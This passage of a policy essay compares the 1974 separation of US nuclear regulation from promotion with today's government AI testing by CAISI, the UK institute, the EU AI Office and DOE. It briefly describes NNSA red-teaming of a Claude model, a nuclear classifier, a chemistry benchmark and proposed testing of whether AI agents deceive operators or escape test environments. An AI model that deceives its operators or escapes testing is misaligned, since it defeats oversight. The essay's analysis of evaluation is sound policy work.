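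The cuts continued in 1987. The trade magazine Nuclear News reported in *1987 NRC budget* that most of a $26 million cut to the NRC's budget came from research contracts with the national laboratories. From 1990, Congress also required the NRC to recover most of its costs through fees, mainly from plant owners. At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001), Harold Ray, an executive at the utility Southern California Edison, blamed these fees for the decline in research. Owners had little reason to pay for studies of reactors they did not operate. That may explain why research funding did not recover, but the steepest fall came before 1990.

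### What the reviewers thought was lost

The most critical outside review was the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, a chapter of the 1986 report. The committee warned that all the large American facilities for experiments on current commercial reactors were due to close. Fewer and fewer of the NRC's senior research staff had done research themselves. This loss of expertise had accelerated since the NRC merged its research office with the office that wrote standards and put the head of standards in charge.

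The committee also found "virtually no human factors research" in the annual budget, seven years after operators' mistakes had helped destroy a reactor. It did not say how much the NRC should spend. Senior staff's opinions of the budget ranged from "grossly inadequate" to a suggestion that it could still be cut a little, and the committee thought management problems had to be fixed before anyone could settle on a figure.

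In 2001 a 17-member panel under Kenneth Rogers, a former NRC commissioner, reviewed the programme again. Its members came from industry, government, universities and public interest groups. The NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* summarises their view that funding was dangerously low, staff expertise had eroded in some fields and the laboratories' test facilities were becoming obsolete. Rogers estimated the shortfall at $4 million to $12 million a year. The panel included people from DOE and the utilities, so the concern extended beyond the NRC and its critics.

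Some of the lost expertise would be hard to replace. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program*, also from 2001, gives reactor fuel as an example. The NRC needs fuel specialists only occasionally, few contractors have them, and those available may be too close to plant owners. The committee thought very few subjects justified the cost of keeping such specialists. It said earlier attempts to identify those subjects had used overly broad criteria, and NRC staff had listed 29 core research areas in NRC (1998).

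In November 2021, a more favourable review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the NRC's research programme still met the agency's needs and let staff maintain their core skills. This weakens any claim that the cuts of the 1980s ruined the NRC's technical judgment. However, the committee reviewed a larger research office than the NRC now plans to keep, at a time when few companies had applied to build advanced reactors.

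### Pressure on research and access to fuel

The 2001 meeting also included a claim that the NRC itself had interfered with research. Edwin Lyman, scientific director of the Nuclear Control Institute, a public interest group, quoted Kenneth Bergeron, a recently retired Sandia National Laboratories researcher who had helped write an NRC-funded study of ice condenser containments, which use ice to absorb steam after an accident. Bergeron said, "I personally resisted pressure to whitewash the issues for four years." According to Bergeron, NRC managers asked for more detail where it might make the results look better and passed over questions that might reveal new problems. He believed that budget cuts had made contractors less objective, presumably because they were competing for less work.

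This is one researcher's account, relayed by a group concerned about plans for two of the plants with these containments. Thomas Murley, a former senior NRC manager on the same panel, said he had found no fundamental problems in how the agency planned and used research. But Bergeron says the pressure came from the regulator, which was paying for the study, and separation from DOE does nothing to reduce the risk of such pressure.

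Lyman also gave an example involving DOE, the promoting agency. DOE wanted commercial reactors to use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, and the NRC's research office wanted irradiated samples from a planned trial so that it could run its own tests. Lyman said DOE had not been very cooperative. DOE would control the planned examination at Oak Ridge, although it had a stake in the programme. Section 205 required DOE to help, but the NRC could only ask for the fuel.

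Manufacturers could withhold samples too. New information suggested that alloys similar to some newer types of fuel cladding might become brittle much faster than the older material in a loss-of-coolant accident. Many American reactors were already using the newer cladding. The NRC asked the manufacturers for fresh and irradiated samples to test at Argonne, and Lyman reported that they were unenthusiastic. In both cases the NRC had the money and a laboratory willing to do the work, but someone with an interest in the result controlled the material.

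DOE's representative, Shane Johnson, told the same meeting that the NRC needed to rethink its idea of independence. He argued that nuclear technology was now better understood and that separate confirmatory research was a poor use of limited money, so the NRC should work with industry and other agencies. This could save money, and most of the Rogers panel wanted more cooperation. But the panel said the NRC should help set the objectives of any study it intended to use, and should not rely solely on advice from organisations that might get the work. That year DOE's national laboratories had jointly sent the NRC their own proposals, *Future Directions for NRC Research DOE National Laboratory Recommendations* (2001).

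### Laboratories, industry, management or money

Dependence on DOE's laboratories is the explanation most closely tied to the 1974 split. The laboratories received 86 per cent of the NRC's research contracts in 1975 and still received 83 per cent in 1986. The National Academies' review committee doubted that the NRC had consciously decided they were the best choice for so much of the work. It attributed the pattern to habit, the ease of sending money to another federal agency, the laboratories' staff and equipment, and the wish to stay independent of industry by avoiding contractors who also worked for it. Avoiding those contractors made the NRC more dependent on DOE, which promoted nuclear power.

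That dependence limited the NRC's access to facilities and materials, but there is little evidence that DOE used it to suppress findings. Los Alamos's research on clogged emergency pumps, for example, led to expensive changes at commercial plants. At Three Mile Island, the NRC had not put together information from its own inspectors and the plants it regulated, a failure the laboratories did not cause.

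Closeness to industry fits the complaints of 1987 and 1997 better. It could explain why the NRC let plants decline, and perhaps why some AEC attitudes survived Congress's attempt to separate regulation from promotion. It explains the narrow research programme less well, since studying small leaks would have cost plant owners nothing until the NRC acted on the results.

The research budget was growing rapidly before 1979, so a shortage of money cannot explain the failures of those years. Later, a shortage did contribute to the loss of test facilities and specialists. But even in 1986 the NRC had about $108 million for research and chose to spend almost none of it on human error.

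Weak management explains more of the NRC's record than any other single cause. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries and the National Academies' review committee all criticised the NRC's leadership. The review committee found that the research and licensing offices exchanged formal requests and reports but seldom discussed the work closely, and that the commissioners gave the research programme little direction. The research office's long-range plans mostly described projects already under way. The committee also thought that the NRC's failure to use research to settle safety questions made it harder to justify the budget to Congress. Poor management therefore probably contributed to the shortage of money, which in turn made the research office harder to manage.

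The NRC could have corrected many of these faults without owning a laboratory. It could have combined reports of stuck valves, paid for research on operators and made its engineers talk to each other more often. Its own laboratory would have helped more with getting test time and keeping specialists employed, though a budget cut could have closed it too.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can measure how much independence the NRC lost by leaving the laboratories with the agency that promoted nuclear power, because the United States never had a second reactor regulator with its own laboratories to compare it with. The research centre in San Antonio is the closest comparison, but it dealt mainly with nuclear waste, and the Yucca Mountain hearings never finished. Comparing the NRC with the AEC does not isolate the effect of the split either, because over the same years the industry grew, the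 courts demanded more environmental review, and public trust in government fell.

The safety record cannot show whether separation made the regulator independent. American plants have not had another core meltdown since 1979, over roughly 4,700 reactor-years (about 100 reactors running for 47 years). The Reactor Safety Study estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives an expected 0.24 or so over that period. If the true risk were three times as high, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none, so a mediocre regulator could have had the same record by luck.

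Studies that nobody carried out are even harder to count. If an NRC engineer decided against requesting an experiment because DOE was unlikely to provide the fuel, or a laboratory researcher left an awkward question out of a proposal, there may be no record of it.

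## Where government AI testers get their expertise and access

The NRC relies on DOE's laboratories for much of its research, but it can refuse a company a licence until it gets the data it wants. The main American body that tests AI models has no such power, because no federal law requires a licence for an AI model. It can examine the leading companies' models before release only because the companies have agreed, so it depends mostly on the industry. The exception is nuclear weapons, because DOE has the expertise to judge a model's answers about them, though DOE also promotes AI.

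### The American testing centre

The testing body is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its full name and lists its duties. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so the new name does not limit the office to future systems.

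CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones, looks for backdoors in the foreign ones, and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

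That last duty is promotional, and CAISSI has others like it. In March 2026, NIST listed support for the spread of AI through the American economy first among CAISSI's focus areas (NIST, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that NIST asked Congress to raise CAISSI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, for reasons that included "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors. CAISSI handles testing and promotion in one office, whereas the AEC kept its regulatory staff separate from its reactor developers after 1961.

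There is a case for having one office both test AI models and promote the American AI industry. Fixing a security hole gives a company a better product to sell, and companies may share more with an office they see as an ally. But CAISI could eventually find that a leading American model is too dangerous to release, and that finding would not advance American AI adoption or dominance.

CAISI has very little money. Congress gives it about $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The $11 million for CAISI in NIST's budget is about 1.3 per cent of what NIST spends on its laboratory programmes, and a sixth of the NRC's research budget for the same year.

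CAISI's staff are better than one would expect from its budget. According to Transformer, an AI news site, many people in Washington think it has some of the best technical talent in the government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. AI companies can pay such people far more than the government can. CAISI also takes on guest researchers and works with non-profit groups, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

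Hiring from the industry brings in knowledge that the government lacks, but it can cause political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was still acting director.

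### Access by agreement

CAISI has agreements with five of the largest American developers that let the government test their models before the public can use them. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the older agreements changed to reflect the Commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

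Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on what CAISSI finds. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISSI also had little role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. The government can evidently stop a model without a licensing law, but CAISSI's testers don't make that decision.

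On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the leading role in testing AI models for cybersecurity risks to agencies outside the Commerce Department. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The Commerce Department only has to be consulted, through the head of NIST.

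The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developers' confidential information and intellectual property. That part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

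Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows far more about cyberattacks than a measurement agency does. But CAISSI now leads only unclassified evaluations, so some of the government's best AI specialists work in a different agency from the people with access to classified information. In 1974 Congress required other agencies to help the NRC with research, but it has not written CAISSI's duties into law, so CAISSI has no comparable right to help from the NSA or DOE.

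### A chemistry test from Scale AI

CAISSI also gets outside help in writing tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, released a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale developed the test under a joint research agreement with CAISSI. Federal law lets an agency contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement but doesn't let it pay the company, which suits CAISSI's small budget.

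DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals, each of which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale then tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly.

The models' decisions about when to refuse were more worrying than their chemistry. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and a high risk, but found no such pattern. Models answered most questions even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The test is less informative about whether a beginner could make anything dangerous, since a correct written answer is only one step towards a working chemical. Measuring how much a model helps a beginner do that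 is a separate problem, and CAISSI is taking comments on draft guidance for it until February 2027.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, much as the NRC decides what it wants a laboratory to study. Scale built the test, ran it and presented the results, and it would like to do the same in other fields. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, told FedScoop that Scale could "build this over and over again" for the government, but that the government must interpret the results and make policy. To do that well, CAISI has to be an informed buyer even when it pays nothing, with staff who can tell whether a question measures danger or just textbook knowledge.

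Scale's private customers are another reason for caution. The NRC would require a contractor in that position to disclose similar work for anyone with an interest in the outcome, and a company that helps developers improve their models could have such an interest. However, Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, because a leaked test soon measures memory.

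### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for spreading AI through the British economy. Like CAISI, the institute has no regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which works out to nearly $90 million using Transformer's figure for CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's annual budget at about an eighth of the institute's, which would make the institute's budget about $80 million.

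The institute also seems to have more influence. It contributes to British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main adviser on computer security. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as interim director. These connections give the institute access to security expertise and decision-makers, though it has no formal power over companies. They also tie it closely to a government that wants AI to succeed.

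OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both contain evidence of the British institute's skill. Each lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported problems privately, so this does not prove that it missed them. But the British testers have contributed more to the public record on these American models than the US government's own testers have. The two bodies have agreed to share research and testing, and have done some work jointly.

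The EU AI Office, by contrast, enforces a law, the EU's AI Act of 2024. It is part of the European Commission, which also funds and promotes European AI. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model if the documents are not enough. It can require access to the model through the developer's systems or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed such fines from August 2026.

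This is much closer to the NRC's authority over its applicants, but it does not give the AI Office the knowledge to use that access well. An inspector who can demand source code still has to know what to look for, and the developer's engineers will know the system better than the inspector does.

### DOE as tester and promoter

Only someone who understands nuclear weapons can judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is right, and much of that knowledge is secret. Most of it is held by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and by the laboratories that design them. DOE leads government-wide testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the department's *AI*. It also coordinates the government's work on chemical and biological threats.

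The Commerce Department's testers therefore need the same laboratories that the NRC does. In a memorandum, the Department of Energy (2024) and the Commerce Department planned to draw on the national laboratories to evaluate AI models together, and to set up facilities for testing. In 1998, the NRC looked for private alternatives to the laboratories and found some in most fields. A similar search for expertise in weapons design would be of little use, because the law restricts that knowledge to the government and its contractors.

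The Department of Energy (DOE) is also one of the government's main promoters of AI. It runs the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to build a national AI platform for scientific research, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The department has organised all 17 national laboratories into teams that prepare scientific data, provide computing and develop AI models. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* announced funding for a science cloud and a consortium to build models.

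The Department of Energy (DOE) needs the AI companies for the Genesis Mission. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* says that each of the 24 had either offered to take part or was already working with DOE or its laboratories. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists all 24, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the same five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI had already deployed its models in the laboratories when it signed.

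DOE is checking whether these companies' models could help someone build a bomb while relying on the same companies for one of its most important programmes. This is the nearest equivalent in AI to the AEC's position before 1974. The laboratories have the same kind of stake as the AEC's reactor developers had, because a finding that delayed a model could delay their own work.

DOE did not create the leading AI models and does not own them, so its reputation depends less on them than the AEC's did on the breeder. Protecting nuclear secrets is also one of the NNSA's central duties. If it passed a model that gave away bomb designs, it would have failed at its own job, whereas Shaw could neglect light-water safety and still be doing what the commissioners asked of him. The conflict is probably worse for other risks. For instance, a DOE scientist who finds that a model is good at cyberattacks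 has less institutional reason to insist on a delay.

NNSA's separation from the rest of DOE offers only partial protection, because the Genesis Mission also uses NNSA's data and research facilities. NIST, CAISI's parent, joined the programme in August 2026. According to NIST (2026), it is taking part through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, so CAISI is not directly involved.

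No public evidence suggests that DOE has softened a test result for a Genesis partner. But most results about nuclear weapons have to stay secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA worked together

The best-documented test of an AI model for nuclear risks shows how much a government tester can need the developer's cooperation, even on a subject where the government has nearly all the expertise. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work involved a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed no one had used a leading AI model in such an environment before.

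Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It should flag someone asking how to build a weapon but not a student asking how a reactor works. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs. According to FedScoop, the classifier was tested on more than 300 invented prompts, and the NNSA confirmed whether it had judged them correctly. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing and began using the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

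If the 96 per cent refers to those prompts, the classifier got about a dozen wrong. A few hundred invented examples cannot cover everything users might ask, so its performance in use matters more. Anthropic said early data suggested it was working well, but the company holds the conversations, and protecting users' privacy is a good reason not to give them all to a weapons agency. The NNSA therefore has to rely on Anthropic's account for much of this.

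Each side contributed something the other could not get elsewhere. The NNSA knew which information was dangerous, and Anthropic had the model, the users and the power to change the product. Anthropic also announced the results and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group. This publicity carried little risk for Anthropic, because a classifier that catches people trying to build bombs reflects well on it. The arrangement would face a harder test if the NNSA found a serious problem just before a profitable release and Anthropic disagreed.

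### Who controls what a tester needs

The table compares the sources of five things an AI tester needs. Developers keep "closed" models on their own computers, while anyone can download "open-weight" models.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | A small government team and outside partners | A government team more than three times as large | Commission staff and experts they appoint | Mostly employees of laboratory contractors |
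| Computing power | Developers, for closed models | Developers, for closed models | Developers, for closed models | DOE has its own supercomputers; developers run their own services |
| Access to closed models | Developers, by agreement | Developers, by agreement | Developers, but the law can compel them | Developers, by agreement |
| Test methods | CAISSI, with partners such as Scale | The institute | The AI Office and its experts | The NNSA and the laboratories |
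| Secret knowledge of threats | The NSA and DOE | British security agencies | Mainly national governments | DOE, for nuclear weapons |

Developers control access to closed models everywhere except in the EU. An outside tester typically sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer decides which version to provide and for how long, and whether the tester can switch off safeguards to see what the model would do without them. The developer may also be able to see the questions. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to build such models, and only they know in detail how they trained each one.

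Governments have more secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks than the companies do, and they can write their own tests. CAISI, the British institute and the NNSA all test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates its case when it describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. But outside the EU, governments test models on terms that the companies have accepted, which supports the federation's underlying concern.

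Shaw's division of the AEC controlled the experiments, but the government owned LOFT and could have given the AEC's regulators more say over it at any time, as Congress did in 1974. Reorganising the government would not, however, give CAISI control of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which are privately owned.

### Who can publish the results

CAISSI also needs the White House's permission to publish some of its work. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but wanted CAISSI to publish its research "to the extent possible" so that other researchers and companies could build on it.

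The public has mainly lost CAISSI's reports on how safely particular models perform. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November was too broad in saying that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since announced draft guidance from CAISSI on measuring how much models help their users, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. There is also at least one exception among the reports on particular models. NIST's news listings include CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, a week after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the restrictions.

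Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how to make a model attack a power station would help attackers. But that does not justify withholding a general finding that a model's safeguards are weak. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and money.

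The difference between open-weight and closed models makes the restriction more damaging. CAISI did not need a Chinese company's permission to test GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April, and other researchers can download the same models and check its work. They cannot do that with a closed American model, so if the government keeps its assessment secret, they have to rely largely on what the developer publishes.

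## Ways to separate AI testing from AI promotion, compared with the 1974 split

American government testers see closed AI models before release because developers agree to it, and the testers publish when the White House allows it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give AI testing a firmer legal basis. The leading bills would all place the testers, or the officials who would supervise private testers, in the Commerce Department or DOE, both of which promote AI. None would create a separate agency, as Congress did for nuclear regulation in 1974.

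### Testing inside a promoting department

The least disruptive plan is to keep CAISI, the small testing centre that NIST now calls CAISSI, in the Commerce Department and write it into law. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do this in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that wasn't enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

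Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but would not necessarily protect the people who run it. Under the House Science Committee's text (2026), the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, must appoint a director with suitable experience. Those rules would not have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns after four days. Stronger protection would include a fixed term for the director, a separate budget and a right to publish. Even these might not be enough, since President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner although Congress had protected commissioners from dismissal without cause.

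The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would put testing in DOE instead. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part in a DOE testing programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

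CAISI has no comparable powers. But the bill would require a developer only to take part and supply the material. DOE would send the developer a report on the risks and advise Congress, and the developer could release the model regardless of the test results.

The bill also has no clause on funding, conflicts of interest or public reports. DOE could test a company's model while relying on the same company for the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to build AI for science, and would not have to publish what it found. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including whether a new agency is needed. DOE, which promotes AI, would therefore advise Congress on whether to move the work to another agency. In 1974, by contrast, Congress let the president's budget office, which did not run the laboratories, decide how many researchers the NRC needed.

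Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and Trump had dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a hoax.

The argument for choosing DOE is that its laboratories have many technical experts, more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers according to the Office of Sen. Manchin's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill. The bill would have had DOE both develop AI and evaluate its risks, with $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a summary in a database of AI legislation. This would have nearly recreated the AEC's dual role, but Congress did not pass the bill. Another U.S. Senate bill from 2024 proposed an AI safety review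 office in the Commerce Department.

The newest plan for government testing is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Two Democrats and a Republican published its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.

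This resembles the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at nuclear plants. An evaluator working at the company can examine a model while engineers can still change it, and can notice things that never reach a written report. But after a year of working beside the engineers, the evaluator may also come to share their assumptions. Choosing CAISI also means that, unless Congress removes its promotional duties, the office that helps American companies spread their AI would police how they build it. The AEC's commissioners similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975.

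### Private evaluators with a government licence

Other bills would leave most of the evaluation to private organisations. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would each have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The rule would cover companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years.

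The verifier would judge whether a developer's safety measures kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or 90 days after a full finding. The summary includes access for verifiers to "materials, records, and assessments" but does not mention running their own tests on the model, so they might only check the developer's tests.

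The July bill went to House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own new rules on the same subjects, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on private verifiers, but it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This would write into law a licence like the one a nuclear plant needs. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration's interventions since April already amount to licensing, although the president's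 June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Anthropic has drafted a bill too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The company says the draft contains sensible policies it has advocated since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the bill is weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

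A ban on payment by results deals with only the crudest form of influence, because any evaluator still wants next year's contract. If the only customers were the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI, an evaluator that lost one could lose a large share of its income. Under the NRC's conflict rules, this would count as a threat to the evaluator's objectivity. The July version of FRONTIER addressed this problem by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

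The NRC's funding suggests a better arrangement. Plant owners pay most of the agency's costs through fees, but the NRC chooses the laboratory and writes the statement of work. AI developers could likewise pay a fee to the government, which would assign an evaluator to each of them so that they could not choose the one they expected to be most lenient.

Companies may soon face outside audits even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Industry had earlier objected to the June draft that became FRONTIER, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

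Government and private testing can also be combined. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that both government and private testers should continuously test advanced models against federal standards. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that tests on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while private testers might be able to judge whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. This division is sensible because it gives each test to the people with the relevant expertise. Someone would still have to decide what to do when a model passed one set of tests and failed the other.

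### Designs that Congress has not taken up

A separate agency that bought research from government laboratories would most closely resemble the NRC. Among the leading bills, only the Risk Evaluation Act comes close, by listing a new agency among the things DOE might recommend. Such an agency could refuse to rely on a laboratory with a conflict of interest, but the laboratories best able to judge nuclear risks belong to DOE, which works with the leading AI companies.

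A separate agency with its own laboratory and computing would depend less on DOE. This would be easier to arrange for AI than it was for reactors, because anyone can rent computers to run an open-weight model, while LOFT, the Idaho test reactor, had no substitute available for rent. In June the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to shared computing and data. A testing agency could use something similar for unclassified work. For secret tests it would need secure machines, and to run closed models on them it would need the developers' permission or a legal right.

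A dedicated non-profit centre could refuse all work for AI developers, much as the NRC's centre in San Antonio originally worked only on the agency's nuclear waste programme. Federal purchasing rules already let agencies sponsor such centres, so Congress would mainly need to provide the money. In 2007 the San Antonio contract was worth almost $25 million a year, more than the House science committee's bill would authorise for all of CAISI. A centre with a single sponsor is also vulnerable if that sponsor's priorities change, as the San Antonio centre was when the waste repository stalled.

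| Design | Closest proposal or existing example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester inside a promoting department | House bill to put CAISI into law | Approved by committee in June |
| | Risk Evaluation Act (DOE) | Introduced in 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| | SAFE AI Act (Commerce) | Discussion draft |
| Separate agency that buys from laboratories | The NRC | For AI, only an option DOE might recommend |
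| Separate agency with its own laboratory | None for AI | Not in the leading bills |
| Dedicated non-profit centre | The NRC's centre in San Antonio | Not in the leading bills |
| Licensed or registered private evaluators | FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July and since revised |
| | MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December |
| | Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers |

Any of these bills not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress.

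### How well the nuclear comparison fits

Nuclear comparisons are common in debates about AI, but they usually don't address how one government should divide testing from promotion. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspection body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither the text of the Risk Evaluation Act nor the official summary of the July FRONTIER Act mentions the AEC or the NRC. The lessons below are therefore inferences from the nuclear record, and the bills' sponsors may not accept them.

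The largest difference is in who employs the experts. In 1974 many of the people who understood reactor safety worked at government laboratories, so Congress could secure their help for the NRC by passing a law about government agencies. Today the people who know most about an advanced AI model usually work for the company that built it. A law like section 205 of the 1974 Act, which required other agencies to help the NRC, would cover the weapons specialists at DOE and the cyber specialists at the NSA, but not the engineers at Google or Anthropic.

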